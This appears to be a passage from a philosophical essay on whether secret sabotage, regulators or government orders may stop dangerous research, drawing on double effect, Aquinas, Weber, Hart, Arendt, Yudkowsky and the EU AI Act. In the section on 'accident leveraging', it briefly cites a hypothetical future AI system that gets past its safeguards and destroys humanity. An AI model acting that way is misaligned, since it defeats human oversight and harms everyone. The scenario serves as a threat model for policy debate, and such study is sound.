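Benjamin also wrote that the principles of natural law lead only to "bottomless casuistry", or endless argument about cases, when people try to use them to judge means. The followers of Aquinas did produce a great deal of casuistry, much of it about double effect, the principle that harm may sometimes be foreseen as a side effect but never intended as an end or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, under which a person may do something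 with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

1. The act in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Many modern defenders add that the person must try to keep the harm as small as possible. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that soldiers should accept extra risk to do this.

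The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, while the other bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Even if both kill the same number of people, defenders of the principle say that only the first may be acting permissibly, because the second needs the deaths for his plan to work.

Suppose the employee disables the machine because the work can't go on without it. The damage has to be her means, since breaking something by accident isn't sabotage. It would be hasty to count that damage as the "bad effect" and so rule out all sabotage under the third condition. People developed the principle for grave harms, above all death, and a surgeon may amputate a leg as a means to saving a life. Whether she may damage the machine depends on the first condition, and so on whether she is wronging its owner, which we can't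 settle using double effect.

In a second version of the story, she knows that a guard may get hurt when the machine fails. She doesn't want this, and her plan would work just as well if he had gone home. The injury is a side effect, so her plan can meet the second and third conditions. But it meets the first only if disabling the machine was itself permissible. Aquinas holds that someone who accidentally causes a death while doing something unlawful is guilty of that death. He says the same about someone who causes a death by doing something lawful without proper care.

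Even if the sabotage were permissible and she never meant to hurt the guard, she would still have to show that the danger was serious enough to justify the risk to him, that she had looked for a safer way, and that she had not treated a 10 per cent chance of disaster as a certainty.

In a third version she damages the machine to frighten her colleagues into resigning. She is now like the second pilot, though the harm is much smaller, because her plan depends on the fear and would fail if the staff stayed calm. She might break the same machine on the same night as in the first version. Telling colleagues honestly that the research is dangerous may also frighten them, but it gives them a reason to fear the technology, whereas the sabotage makes them afraid of her.

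### Aquinas on need, self-defence and authority

If double effect doesn't settle whether the employee wrongs the owner, we can turn to Aquinas's account of property. His most promising argument for her concerns desperate need. He thinks that human law divides things among owners, but that the things themselves exist to meet human needs, so a starving man may take bread from someone else. Aquinas writes that this is not properly theft. He allows it whether the man acts openly or secretly, and he also lets people take things for a neighbour in similar need.

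Aquinas holds that someone in great need who takes a thing isn't stealing if the owner doesn't need it herself. This looks like a verbal trick that lets him say both that theft is always wrong and that the starving man may eat. *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (2023) defends him, arguing that only his view fits a set of common-sense judgements about when people may take things and when they may keep them.

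The argument allows a person to act secretly and on behalf of others, which favours the employee. But it also requires that the need be manifest and urgent, and that there be no other remedy. Anyone can see that a starving man is starving, whereas a 10 per cent estimate by informed people isn't manifest in that way, however well they have reasoned. We also don't know from the case whether the danger is near or whether she has tried other ways of raising the alarm. Destroying a thing also differs from using it. The hungry man needs the bread, but nobody needs the laboratory's machine, and the employee only wants it not to work. Anscombe's firebreak is a closer case because a machine is destroyed there too, but the person who blows it up is still using it for something.

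Aquinas says that anyone may kill a wild beast, but killing a domestic animal requires authority because of the loss to its owner. A machine in a lawful laboratory is more like the domestic animal. His general rule is that a private person may do anything for the common good that harms nobody, but if it harms someone, the decision belongs to whoever has charge of the whole community. He also regards damage to a person's possessions as an injury to that person.

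Being right about the danger wouldn't justify sabotage, either. Aquinas considers a man who secretly takes back his own property from someone who is keeping it unjustly. The man does the keeper no injustice, but he still sins by ignoring the order of justice and making himself the judge. Aquinas is unlikely to be more lenient toward someone who destroys another person's property.

Aquinas's discussion of self-defence helps her even less. He argues that a man who repels an attacker may cause the attacker's death so long as he intends to save himself and uses no more force than he needs. Only those with public authority, such as soldiers, may intend to kill, and even they sin if they act out of private hatred. Scholars disagree about the details. The Virtue Blog's *Aquinas, self defense, and the new natural law* (2016) argues that Finnis and Grisez have misread him, and Weiss (2017) maintains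 that Aquinas forbids causing the foreseeable death of an innocent person, even if no one intends it. On Weiss's reading, even the pilot who bombs the military target would be acting wrongly. But the passage is about resisting an attack, and the researchers aren't attacking anyone. Whether creating a risk might make them lose their protection against interference is a modern question about liability to defensive harm.

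Aquinas would find the government's closure order the easiest of the four responses to accept, because he assigns coercion for the common good to public authority. But he requires rulers to use that authority justly. He says that princes who unjustly take people's property by force are robbers, and that they sin more gravely than ordinary robbers because they endanger the public justice they are supposed to guard. A government that closed the laboratory to please a competitor would be acting unjustly, even though it had the authority to close it.

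Natural law may therefore permit secret sabotage in a narrow set of cases, but not in the Laboratory case as it stands. If the employee found late one night that a machine was about to release something lethal, and nobody with authority answered the phone, the argument from need would probably justify sabotage, much as it justifies breaking down a stranger's door to put out a fire. The argument is harder to apply to months of lawful research that the regulator has already looked at.

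### Letting accidents happen as warnings

Some recent work on AI raises the opposite problem to sabotage: a plan in which nobody touches any equipment but people may die. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive the development of extremely powerful AI. One way is a worldwide ban on research into such systems. They think governments are unlikely to agree to a ban without a shock, which an accident might provide.

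This leads them to worry that preventing accidents may do hidden harm. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the old safeguards and destroys humanity. They propose "accident leveraging", working to ensure that when an accident or near accident does occur, it leads to a ban on dangerous research. They don't conclude that people should stop preventing accidents, since any given accident would certainly do harm and might do little to bring about a ban.

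In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred describe the strategy as both allowing and using accidents, and doubt that it is permissible. It would make serious harm more likely now for the sake of a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that it would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, while a huge one might come too late. There might be no warning at all if dangerous systems behaved well until they were strong enough to stop doing so. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they campaigned about it afterwards.

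Their alternative is to use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to automation, which in the short run might mean supporting policies that speed automation up. They admit that this faces a similar ethical objection and is "at the very least, ethically dubious". They defend it by arguing that people generally accept automation as a permissible way of harming workers, because it benefits almost everyone in the long run. This defence is weaker than it looks, because people who accept that a firm may replace workers to cut its costs wouldn't necessarily accept somebody encouraging layoffs to make workers desperate.

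Cappelen and colleagues reply that their proposal does not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. Everybody allows accidents in a loose sense, they say, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. The morally relevant sense applies mainly to people whom we ordinarily expect to help and who know they could have prevented the accident.

That is a reasonable defence of someone who campaigns after an accident she couldn't have stopped. But they also suggest that people who take leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after accidents over licensing AI systems beforehand, because licensing is more likely to prevent the accidents. The defence works less well there, since anyone who supported weaker rules for that reason would be relying on the harm.

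Double effect is useful here because it separates intending harm from merely foreseeing it, and someone can intend harm by omission as well as by action. A researcher who leaves accident prevention for other safety work may foresee accidents that she would have stopped, but her new work doesn't need them. By contrast, an engineer who notices a fault in a system and keeps quiet so that the failure will alarm the public is using the victims as a warning, even though he has done nothing in the ordinary sense. Aquinas would not excuse him for merely standing by, since Aquinas holds people responsible for deaths they ought to have prevented.

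These principles make the engineer's silence worse than the employee's sabotage, at least if her sabotage hurts nobody. A court might judge her more harshly, because she has damaged property and he may have broken no law.

### Can intention carry so much weight?

The engineer could say that he intended only the alarm, not any deaths, and that a near accident would have suited him just as well. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and *Niebezpieczne związki. Problem bliskości we współczesnej dyskusji nad zasadą podwójnego skutku* (Chyrowicz, 2023) traces it to an essay by Philippa Foot. Foot imagined a party of cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They have dynamite, and they might claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and that his death is an unfortunate side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous, but it is surprisingly hard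 to state a rule that shows what is wrong with it.

The best-known reply is Warren Quinn's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 1989 that we ask whether a person harms the victims by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves his purpose, rather than whether he intends the harm itself. This test applies to the cave explorers and to the saboteur who frightens her colleagues. Quinn also thought it harder to defend doctors who leave some patients untreated to learn how a new disease develops than doctors who leave the same patients untreated because medicine is scarce. The silent engineer is like the first group of doctors.

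This reply makes it hard to defend an absolute ban on using people as a means. Shelly Kagan notes that if someone shoved a soldier onto a grenade to save the others, we would certainly say that he intended the harm to the soldier. A soldier who throws himself on the grenade then seems to intend the harm as a means too, yet nearly everyone admires him for it. So using a person as a means can't always be wrong, and Quinn didn't think it was. He held only that harm intended as a means needs a greater benefit to justify it than the same harm as a side effect. His principle is more believable than an absolute ban, but it gives up what Anscombe and Finnis most wanted to keep, because a large enough benefit might justify anything. Threshold deontologists accept a limit roughly like Quinn's.

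Other critics deny that intention affects whether an act is permissible. Take the two employees who break the same machine on the same night, one to stop the work and one to frighten the staff. If everyone reacts the same way, the damage and the fear are identical, and it seems strange that only one employee acted permissibly. Perhaps their intentions matter when we judge the employees but not when we judge what they did.

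One answer is that an intention is a plan that guides what a person does next. If the staff stay calm, the first employee has no reason to do anything more, but the second has a reason to try something worse. The encyclopedia suggests reading Aquinas on self-defence in a similar way: a man who makes killing his goal will fight more viciously than his safety requires. This answer seems right for campaigns of sabotage, where people adjust their methods as they go, but it is less convincing for a single quick act.

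Another defence of double effect holds that an act is permissible if someone could have done it with a good intention, whatever the agent actually intended. Frugé (2018) rejects this because he sees no reason to give possible good intentions priority over possible bad ones.

People's moral opinions also influence how they describe intentions. In experiments, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of that result. If a guard gets hurt, people who sympathise with the saboteur will tend to call the injury a side effect, while others will tend to say she meant it. A better test is whether her plan would have worked just as well without the injury, though she may be the only person who knows the answer.

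## Does legal authority make coercive means legitimate?

Defenders of the means-first view rely more on public authority than Aquinas does. They hold that force is legitimate because the right people authorised it in the right way, even if the danger turns out to have been small.

An addition to the Laboratory case shows why this view is attractive. Suppose a safety statute lets the laboratory's safety officer switch off any machine she considers dangerous. She and the employee have read the same evidence and fear the same catastrophe. If the officer switches off a machine, the managers have to accept her decision or appeal against it, but they may call the police if the employee secretly switches off the same machine. Both women do the same thing for the same end, so the difference has to come from the officer's authority.

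Legal authority matters because people who disagree about the danger all think their own aims are good. The researchers may expect the technology to save lives. If sincere belief in a good end allowed the employee to use force, it would also allow the researchers to use force to stop her. A legal procedure gives both sides a decision that they can accept without agreeing about the danger, and that a later government or court can usually reverse.

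### The state and the gunman

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Max Weber defined the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. He defined the state by its means because states had at some time pursued almost every end. On Weber's account, private people, such as a nightclub doorman or a woman fighting off a mugger, may use force only as far as the state permits.

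Weber was describing states, not claiming that their force was morally right. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, quotes a version of his definition in which he explains "legitimate" as "allegedly legitimate". A gang would begin to meet the definition if it controlled a valley for long enough and persuaded the villagers that it had a right to.

The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen compared a tax official with a gangster to explain what separates law from a gang's orders. Both demand money and threaten harm, but only the official's demand is a valid norm, because a higher norm authorises it. The demand rests on a statute, the statute on a constitution, and the constitution perhaps on an earlier one. The chain must end somewhere, so Kelsen said that lawyers presuppose a "basic norm" that people ought to follow the first constitution. They presuppose it only where people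 by and large obey the legal order.

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also began with a gunman. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he pointed out that a gunman's victim is obliged to hand over the money but has no obligation to do so. Legal obligations come from rules, and officials in a working legal system share what Hart called a rule of recognition, a practice that settles which rules count as law. British judges, for example, treat what the Crown in Parliament enacts as law. Unlike Kelsen's basic norm, which lawyers presuppose, the rule of recognition is a social fact that anyone can discover by watching what officials do.

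### From valid law to legitimate authority

The legal positivists Kelsen and Hart thought that whether a rule is law depends on facts such as who enacted it, and that a bad rule can be valid law. Kelsen said that law could have any content. Hart thought that someone who knows a rule is valid still has to decide whether to obey it.

So neither man held the view that Benjamin calls positive law. Positivism is a theory of validity, and by itself it does not imply that whatever people achieve lawfully is just. Benjamin partly saw this. In *Critique of Violence* he says we have to judge the value of positive law's test from a standpoint outside both positive law and natural law, and he looks for that standpoint in the philosophy of history. Most political philosophers have looked for a theory of legitimacy instead.

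The oldest such theory appeals to consent. David Hume objected in 1748 that most people have never agreed to be governed. To say that they agree by staying in the country, he wrote, is like saying that a man freely accepts a captain's authority when he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Consent works better for a laboratory that applied for a licence, since its owners accepted the regulator's rules, but it works badly for the neighbours, who bear the risk without having agreed to those rules.

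According to democratic theories, a law binds people because everyone had an equal say in making it and the losers can campaign to change it. This gives the employee a reason to respect a decision she thinks is mistaken, because overriding it would give her judgement more weight than everyone else's. But the argument is somewhat weaker when the mistake might kill the people who would otherwise vote to correct it.

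Joseph Raz's "service conception", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), depends less on how an authority came to power. It holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. A mountain guide has authority over a hiker if he will do better, by the standards that already apply to him, by following her instructions than by working out the route himself. He should then follow her instructions in place of his own calculations, rather than weigh them as one more consideration.

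Authority of this kind varies from person to person. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. By the same reasoning, an employee who understands the machine better than the regulator does might have no duty to defer to the regulator about how dangerous it is.

This is the strongest support she gets from any theory of legitimacy, but it only frees her to trust her own judgement. It gives her no authority over the researchers, who may also be experts and have no reason to think they would do better by following her. Even experts need common rules when they disagree, because otherwise each will act on their own estimate.

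### Arendt on power and violence

Arendt thought that Weber and most other political theorists had confused power with violence. If power is just the ability to make people obey, she argued, it becomes hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. She discusses an answer from the political theorist Alexander Passerin d'Entrèves, that using force according to law changes the quality of the force. She admired this answer more than any other she had found, but thought it still made power a milder form of violence.

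In her own account, power is people's ability to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group does. Violence relies on tools, so one armed man can use it against a crowd and may get instant obedience, but he can never get power that way. Even a government with far better weapons than its opponents is safe only while its soldiers obey, and whether they obey depends on how many people still support the government.

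Supporters of a government answer challenges to its power by appealing to the past, to how the people came together, while defenders of an act of violence point to a future end. Arendt concludes that "Violence can be justifiable, but it never will be legitimate." She adds that the justification becomes less plausible the further away the end is. Nobody objects to violence in self-defence, because the danger is present and the end immediate.

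This distinction counts against the simplest means-first view as well as against saboteurs. If the police break down the laboratory's door to enforce a closure order, the government's power may be legitimate, but on Arendt's account breaking the door still needs a justification. If the managers would have opened the door when asked, the police had no good reason to break it, even with a valid warrant.

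Arendt's remark about distance in time is less convincing as a general rule. Time usually matters because more can go wrong with a long plan and because a distant danger leaves room for other remedies. If engineers expect a dam to burst in ten years, that is a reason to repair it, not to blow it up tonight. But the last chance to prevent a distant harm may come early. If nobody could control a technology once it existed, it might have to be stopped years before anyone was in danger, and someone who applied Arendt's rule strictly would wait too long.

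Bernstein observes that she also never tried to specify when violence is justified, and he takes her to be talking about killing. Damage to a machine would still need a justification, though perhaps a weaker one.

### Force that people can predict and avoid

Consent, voting and expertise are all reasons to accept an authority. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) looks instead at what it is like to live under lawful force. Yudkowsky, an American writer, thinks that AI far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. He published the essay in April 2026, after a petrol-bomb attack on a chief executive's house, partly to answer people who claim that his views imply such attacks.

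Yudkowsky starts from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, since a person who keeps refusing to pay will eventually face armed officers. As a boy, Yudkowsky concluded from this that government is violence. He still thinks that law rests on force, and that a bullet makes just as big a hole when someone in a tidy uniform fires it. But he now believes there are two importantly different kinds of force.

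People can predict and avoid the violence of a well-functioning state, and lawmakers intend them to. You know that if you pay your taxes, nobody will shoot you. The violence also comes from a few sources, such as the national, state, county and city governments, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. A bandit's violence has none of these features. Yudkowsky thinks most people see a moral difference here, even if some political philosophers don't. He also thinks most people are right to feel less endangered by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for street violence.

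He accepts that predictable force can be unjust. His example is a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of his harvest and gets little in return. This is unjust, but the peasant can at least keep himself safe by complying.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI by proposing a treaty that would keep the expensive chips used to train and run large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He says plainly that states would have to use force against those who defied it. But everyone could know the rule in advance, and almost everyone could obey it without effort, since few people want to spend billions of dollars on an illegal data centre. He also insists on blunt warnings, because people who misunderstand a threat can't avoid it.

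Private attacks would give everyone more people to fear. Yudkowsky also argues that such attacks would not stop AI, but his point about predictability would hold even if some of them worked.

### Parliament, Russia and the protection racket

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable punishments under known norms are better than vigilantism, but saw no argument for equating predictable force with state force. The commenter argued that in the English Civil War, Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament was faithful to norms that the Crown was violating, not because it was part of the state. The commenter added that states can be capricious too, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge under rules that officials routinely ignore.

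The example is good, though it fits the start of the war better than its end. In December 1648 the army forced many members out of the House of Commons, and the remaining members set up a court to try the king without the Lords' consent. Parliament had gone to war to defend established rules and ended up breaking several of them. Even so, the commenter is right that a ruler can be unpredictable while his opponents follow the rules.

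A reader in Russia found the essay's main distinction surprisingly unintuitive, and later attributed this to living there. According to a Russian proverb, the severity of the laws is made up for by the fact that nobody has to follow them. The reader described laws so broad that everyone has broken at least one, including a fraud offence that covers almost any commerce. Officials can then punish whomever they like and call it the rule of law, so nobody can avoid such force by obeying.

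Another commenter asked what people should do when the law refuses to act. The public can neither predict nor avoid the danger in the Laboratory case. A neighbour can stay out of prison by paying his taxes, but he has no similar way to protect himself from the technology. Predictability is therefore a reason for the government to regulate the laboratory, and a regulator who leaves people exposed to the danger fails them by Yudkowsky's own standard.

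These replies show that predictability and statehood don't always go together. Predictability also isn't enough to make force legitimate. A shopkeeper who pays the same gang every Friday can predict and avoid its violence, and if the gang keeps rivals away he has only one source of violence to fear, but he still owes the gang nothing. Yudkowsky has identified a condition that decent law has to meet, and a strong reason to prefer law to private force where the state mostly meets it.

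The employee's case still has a serious problem. The laboratory has followed every rule its managers could have known about, and she damages its equipment for breaking a rule that exists only in her mind. She cannot announce the rule in advance, because the managers would then guard the machine. An organised group could make its attacks more predictable by publishing a list of forbidden technologies. But if one group may do this, others may too, with different lists, and soon nobody could learn all the rules.

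### The European Union's powers over AI companies

The European Union's AI Act is a current example of force that the people subject to it can predict. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The companies' duties began a year earlier, which gave them time to comply before the Commission could punish them.

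The European Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and uses formal powers when these are not enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce the risks. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can also offer commitments to deal with a risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and then close the matter.

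The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. These requirements give the recipient notice that a saboteur would not. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee worried about a model can therefore take her evidence to people with the authority to act on it.

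Even if legal powers are predictable, companies will stop expecting enforcement if regulators don't use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. In an open letter, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow such requests, where necessary, with the Commission's stronger powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

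Outsiders may also reject the authority behind a fine. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act. Americans had no vote in making the EU's rules, so the democratic argument for them is weaker in the United States than in Europe. But a company that sells in Europe chose to enter a market whose rules it can read, and it can avoid them by leaving. It can then keep developing the same model elsewhere, so the EU's enforcement powers are milder than an order to close a laboratory.

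### When the law itself is gravely unjust

A government can meet many of these conditions and still do terrible things. South Africa's pass laws restricted where black people could live and work. They were unjust even though they were predictable. The government published them and enforced them for decades, and a person could often stay out of jail by obeying them.

In 1946 the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, a former justice minister whom the Nazis had dismissed from his university post, argued that the positivist slogan "a law is a law" had left German lawyers defenceless against criminal statutes. Under Radbruch's formula, as it is now known, judges should normally apply an enacted law even if it is unjust, because legal certainty is valuable, but not if its conflict with justice is intolerable. He also held that a statute is not law at all if lawmakers did not even try to be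 just and deliberately denied equality. After reunification, German courts relied on the formula to convict East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape.

Hart and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller debated this approach in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. One of their examples was a woman who wanted to get rid of her husband and in 1944 denounced him for insulting Hitler. A military court sentenced him to death, but the army sent him to the front instead. After the war, a West German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty.

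Hart believed the court had declared the Nazi statute invalid, because he relied on an inaccurate report of the case. He thought it would have been more honest to admit that the statute had been law and then either let the defendant go or punish her under an openly retroactive law. He also thought people see a moral choice more clearly if they can say that something is law but too evil to obey.

Fuller replied that much Nazi law failed as law, whatever its aims. Some statutes were secret, others retroactively legalised murders, and courts ignored the wording of the rules. He later listed eight demands on lawmakers, including that rules be public, clear, possible to obey and followed by officials. The Russian reader complains that Russian laws fail the last two. Hart answered that one could also draw up principles for efficient poisoning, and that a legal system could meet Fuller's demands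 and still be very wicked. Hart seems right about the pass laws, but Fuller also seems right that it is hard to terrorise people through rules that bind officials too.

None of these men thought that legality settles what a person ought to do. Hart would tell a citizen to disobey an evil law, and Radbruch would tell a judge that it isn't law. But neither conclusion justifies sabotage by itself. If the laboratory's permit were so unjust as to be void, the work would be unlawful and a court could stop it, but a private person would still need another reason to stop it herself.

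The regulator's refusal also doesn't look like the injustice Radbruch had in mind. A careful official might decide that a 10 per cent estimate was unreliable, or that the benefits were worth the risk, and could be badly wrong without betraying anyone. It would be different if the regulator had allowed the work because the people likely to die belonged to a minority the government despised.

### The government's order and the employee's act

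The means-first view, combined with a theory of legitimacy, supports the government's order to close the laboratory. The order is legitimate if a government with the standing to rule issues it under a valid law, gives reasons and lets the owners challenge it in court. Since the regulator has already declined to act, it also matters whether ministers have the power to overrule it. If a statute made the regulator independent, the ministers' order might be invalid, and the police would then have no more legal right to close the entrance than the blockaders have.

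On the facts given, the order to close the laboratory is justified as well as legitimate. A 10 per cent chance of killing very many people is a strong reason to stop the work, and the government can compensate the owners or let them reopen if the estimate proves wrong. Legitimacy alone doesn't make the closure wise or proportionate. If the ministers knew that the danger was trivial, the order would be legitimate but unjustified. If they used the law to close only laboratories owned by their opponents, it would be neither.

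A legitimate authority can make some mistakes and still be legitimate. The government would have been entitled to close the laboratory even if the technology would never have caused a disaster. The same applies to the regulator that let the work go on, so the employee can't defeat its authority just by showing that its decision was a mistake, even a very serious one.

Her secret sabotage is not legitimate on any of these accounts. No law authorises it, the people affected have not accepted her as a judge, and the laboratory could not have known how to avoid it. Under Arendt's distinction, it might still be justifiable, as violence in self-defence is. But her act isn't justified because, as with Aquinas's argument from need, the case as it stands shows neither an immediate danger nor a lack of other remedies. If she were the safety officer, with a statutory power to switch off the machine,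 she could do it openly.

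## Can enough be at stake to justify or excuse a wrongful means?

The employee in the Laboratory case has no authority to stop the work, but many people would say this hardly matters if the alternative is a catastrophe. Supporters of the ends-first view generalize that reply. They hold that an act's results determine whether it is right, and that authority, openness and property matter only through their effects. This view is hard to act on because it requires a person to find out what the results will be.

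### Trotsky and Dewey on means and results

In 1937 the American philosopher John Dewey headed an inquiry that cleared the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky of Soviet charges. Novack (1965) recounts that the two men then disagreed in print about ethics. Trotsky wrote *Their Morals and Ours* in February 1938, and Dewey's criticism of it appeared in August. According to the magazine New Politics, Trotsky was answering critics on the left who had asked about his responsibility for the repression of the sailors' revolt at Kronstadt, so he had personal reasons to care whether a good end can justify wrongful means.

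Trotsky argued that only an end can justify a means, and that the end needs a justification too. His ultimate end was to increase people's power over nature and abolish their power over one another. He held that whatever really leads to the liberation of mankind is permissible. He denied that this permits everything, because it rules out methods that set workers against each other, teach them to worship leaders, or try to make the masses happy without their participation. He considered deceiving the masses the greatest of crimes, though he saw nothing wrong with deceiving their enemies.

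Trotsky also opposed individual terror, because he thought theory and experience showed that it could not replace a mass movement. He did not think killing was always wrong. He sympathised with assassins who avenged the oppressed, and thought that in a civil war, blowing up General Franco and his staff would be entirely expedient. Like an assassin, an employee who secretly disables a machine is trying to save people without their participation. Trotsky might have told her to organise her colleagues instead, though he would have had to drop this objection if sabotage worked.

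Dewey (1938), in *John Dewey on Their Morals and Ours*, also rejected eternal moral truths and held that only consequences can justify a means. But he objected that "end" can mean either the actual outcome of an act or what he called the end-in-view, the outcome a person has in mind while acting. For example, a man's idea of the house he wants to build is a tool for directing his work, distinct from the house itself, and he should change his plans if he learns that they will produce a different house.

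Dewey argued that the maxim that the end justifies the means has a bad name because people let the end-in-view justify their methods and then see no need to examine what those methods will do. He thought Trotsky had made this mistake by deducing his methods from the class struggle, which Trotsky called the "law of all laws". A doctor would make the same mistake if he deduced the only way to achieve health from a favourite law of biology and stopped looking at the evidence. Even if a law of history were true, it would not follow that history is heading towards freedom. Dewey did not rule out class struggle, but he said its supporters had to show, from its results, that it leads to liberation and which ways of conducting it do so.

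This is slightly unfair to Trotsky, who appealed to experience when he rejected individual terror, and who denied that his criteria gave automatic answers. Still, Dewey identified a mistake that anyone with an urgent cause can make. If the employee believes that every delay to a dangerous technology makes people safer, she can deduce that she should disable the machine without asking how long the work would stop, who would take it over, or whether the managers would stop listening to worried staff. Four years earlier, Dewey had called some Communist methods "fatal to the very end" that Communists professed, according to Public Seminar's *John Dewey's Encounter with Leon Trotsky* (2014). Secret sabotage could likewise defeat the goal of safety if it led laboratories to hide their problems.

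### Consequences of acts and of rules

Consequentialists judge choices by their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), they first decide which states of affairs are good, and then hold that the right choice is the one that brings about the most good. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count only welfare as good. An act consequentialist applies the test to each act separately, so in the Laboratory case she would choose whichever of the four responses had the best likely results.

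The strongest argument for this view starts from how bad harm is. If killing innocent people is terrible, it seems odd to forbid someone to kill one person when that is the only way to stop others from killing many more. In *Deontology*, Rawling describes the consequentialist as someone who wants to minimise such killings, even if she has to commit one herself. Sabotage that injures nobody is much easier to defend, because breaking a machine is a small wrong compared with the deaths it might prevent. An employee who refused to do it might seem to care more about keeping her own record clean than about the people in danger.

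The usual objection to act consequentialism involves a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs could save them. If killing the healthy patient would have no other effects, act consequentialism requires the surgeon to do it, which most people find monstrous.

Rule consequentialists try to avoid the result by judging rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. If surgeons were allowed to kill patients for their organs, people would be afraid to go to hospital, so the best rule forbids it. The same reasoning counts against the employee. A rule that let staff secretly disable any machine they thought dangerous would apply to all the staff who were wrong as well as the few who were right. A rule requiring them to take their evidence to someone with the power to stop the work would probably save more people.

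The employee could ask for a rule with an exception for catastrophes. As Coady (2018) remarks in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, rule utilitarians usually allow exceptions for much less than a supreme emergency, so they can hardly refuse to consider this one. But people who wrongly believed they faced a catastrophe would use the exception too. It would need conditions that even they could apply correctly, such as an alarm already sounding or a supervisor who cannot be reached.

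If a person somehow knew that breaking the best rule would save thousands of lives, it would seem perverse to follow the rule just because it works well in other cases. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "rule worship" in 1956. Rule consequentialism therefore works best as advice for people who don't know how things will turn out, and that includes nearly everyone who considers sabotage.

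### How bad must the alternative be?

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "let justice be done, though the world perish", and absolutists accept that prohibitions hold whatever the consequences. Others find this fanatical and adopt threshold deontology, which holds that a prohibition applies until the consequences of obeying it become dire enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person may not torture an innocent man to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between the two.

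The threshold can be fixed, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. The second version makes more sense for sabotage, because it should take less to justify breaking a machine than injuring a guard, and much less than killing him.

On that view, a 10 per cent chance of very many deaths seems serious enough to lift the ban on damaging a machine. None of the earlier theories was this favourable to the employee. But however far the danger exceeds the threshold, she still has to show that her act would reduce it and that nothing less harmful would work as well.

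Morality ordinarily leaves people free to look after their own lives and projects. Some threshold deontologists add that this freedom may also give way when the stakes are high enough. If it does, a would-be saboteur could be required, and not just permitted, to commit sabotage, even if she would go to prison for it.

A common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Why should a thousand lives justify torture when nine hundred do not? One reply is that many useful boundaries are vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. This reply works for extreme cases but gives little help to someone near the boundary, who needs it most.

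Larry Alexander pointed out another, odder problem with thresholds, which remains even if they are vague. Suppose the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold for killing an innocent man to save them. A rescuer could then put one more person in danger, which would make it permissible to kill the man and save the others. Threshold deontologists would surely want to add that nobody may create the emergency that justifies an act. The same objection would apply to a campaigner who made a technology look more dangerous to justify sabotage.

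Most of us think it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to spare a million people a headache, even if there were no other way to spare them. But if we may add headaches together, enough of them will cross any threshold we choose. One reply is to count only harms that are reasonably close in seriousness to the wrong being considered, so that no number of headaches could weigh against a death. Under this rule, the fears of the laboratory's neighbours would still count, since they fear for their lives, but an activist couldn't justify violence by adding up the minor annoyances of millions of people.

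Critics also suspect that threshold deontology is really a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the harm a person causes herself, as opposed to harm she fails to prevent. The sliding version may recommend the same acts as such a theory. Even so, the extra weight matters in practice because it requires the saboteur to show a large benefit, whereas an act consequentialist would require only a benefit slightly greater than the cost of the machine.

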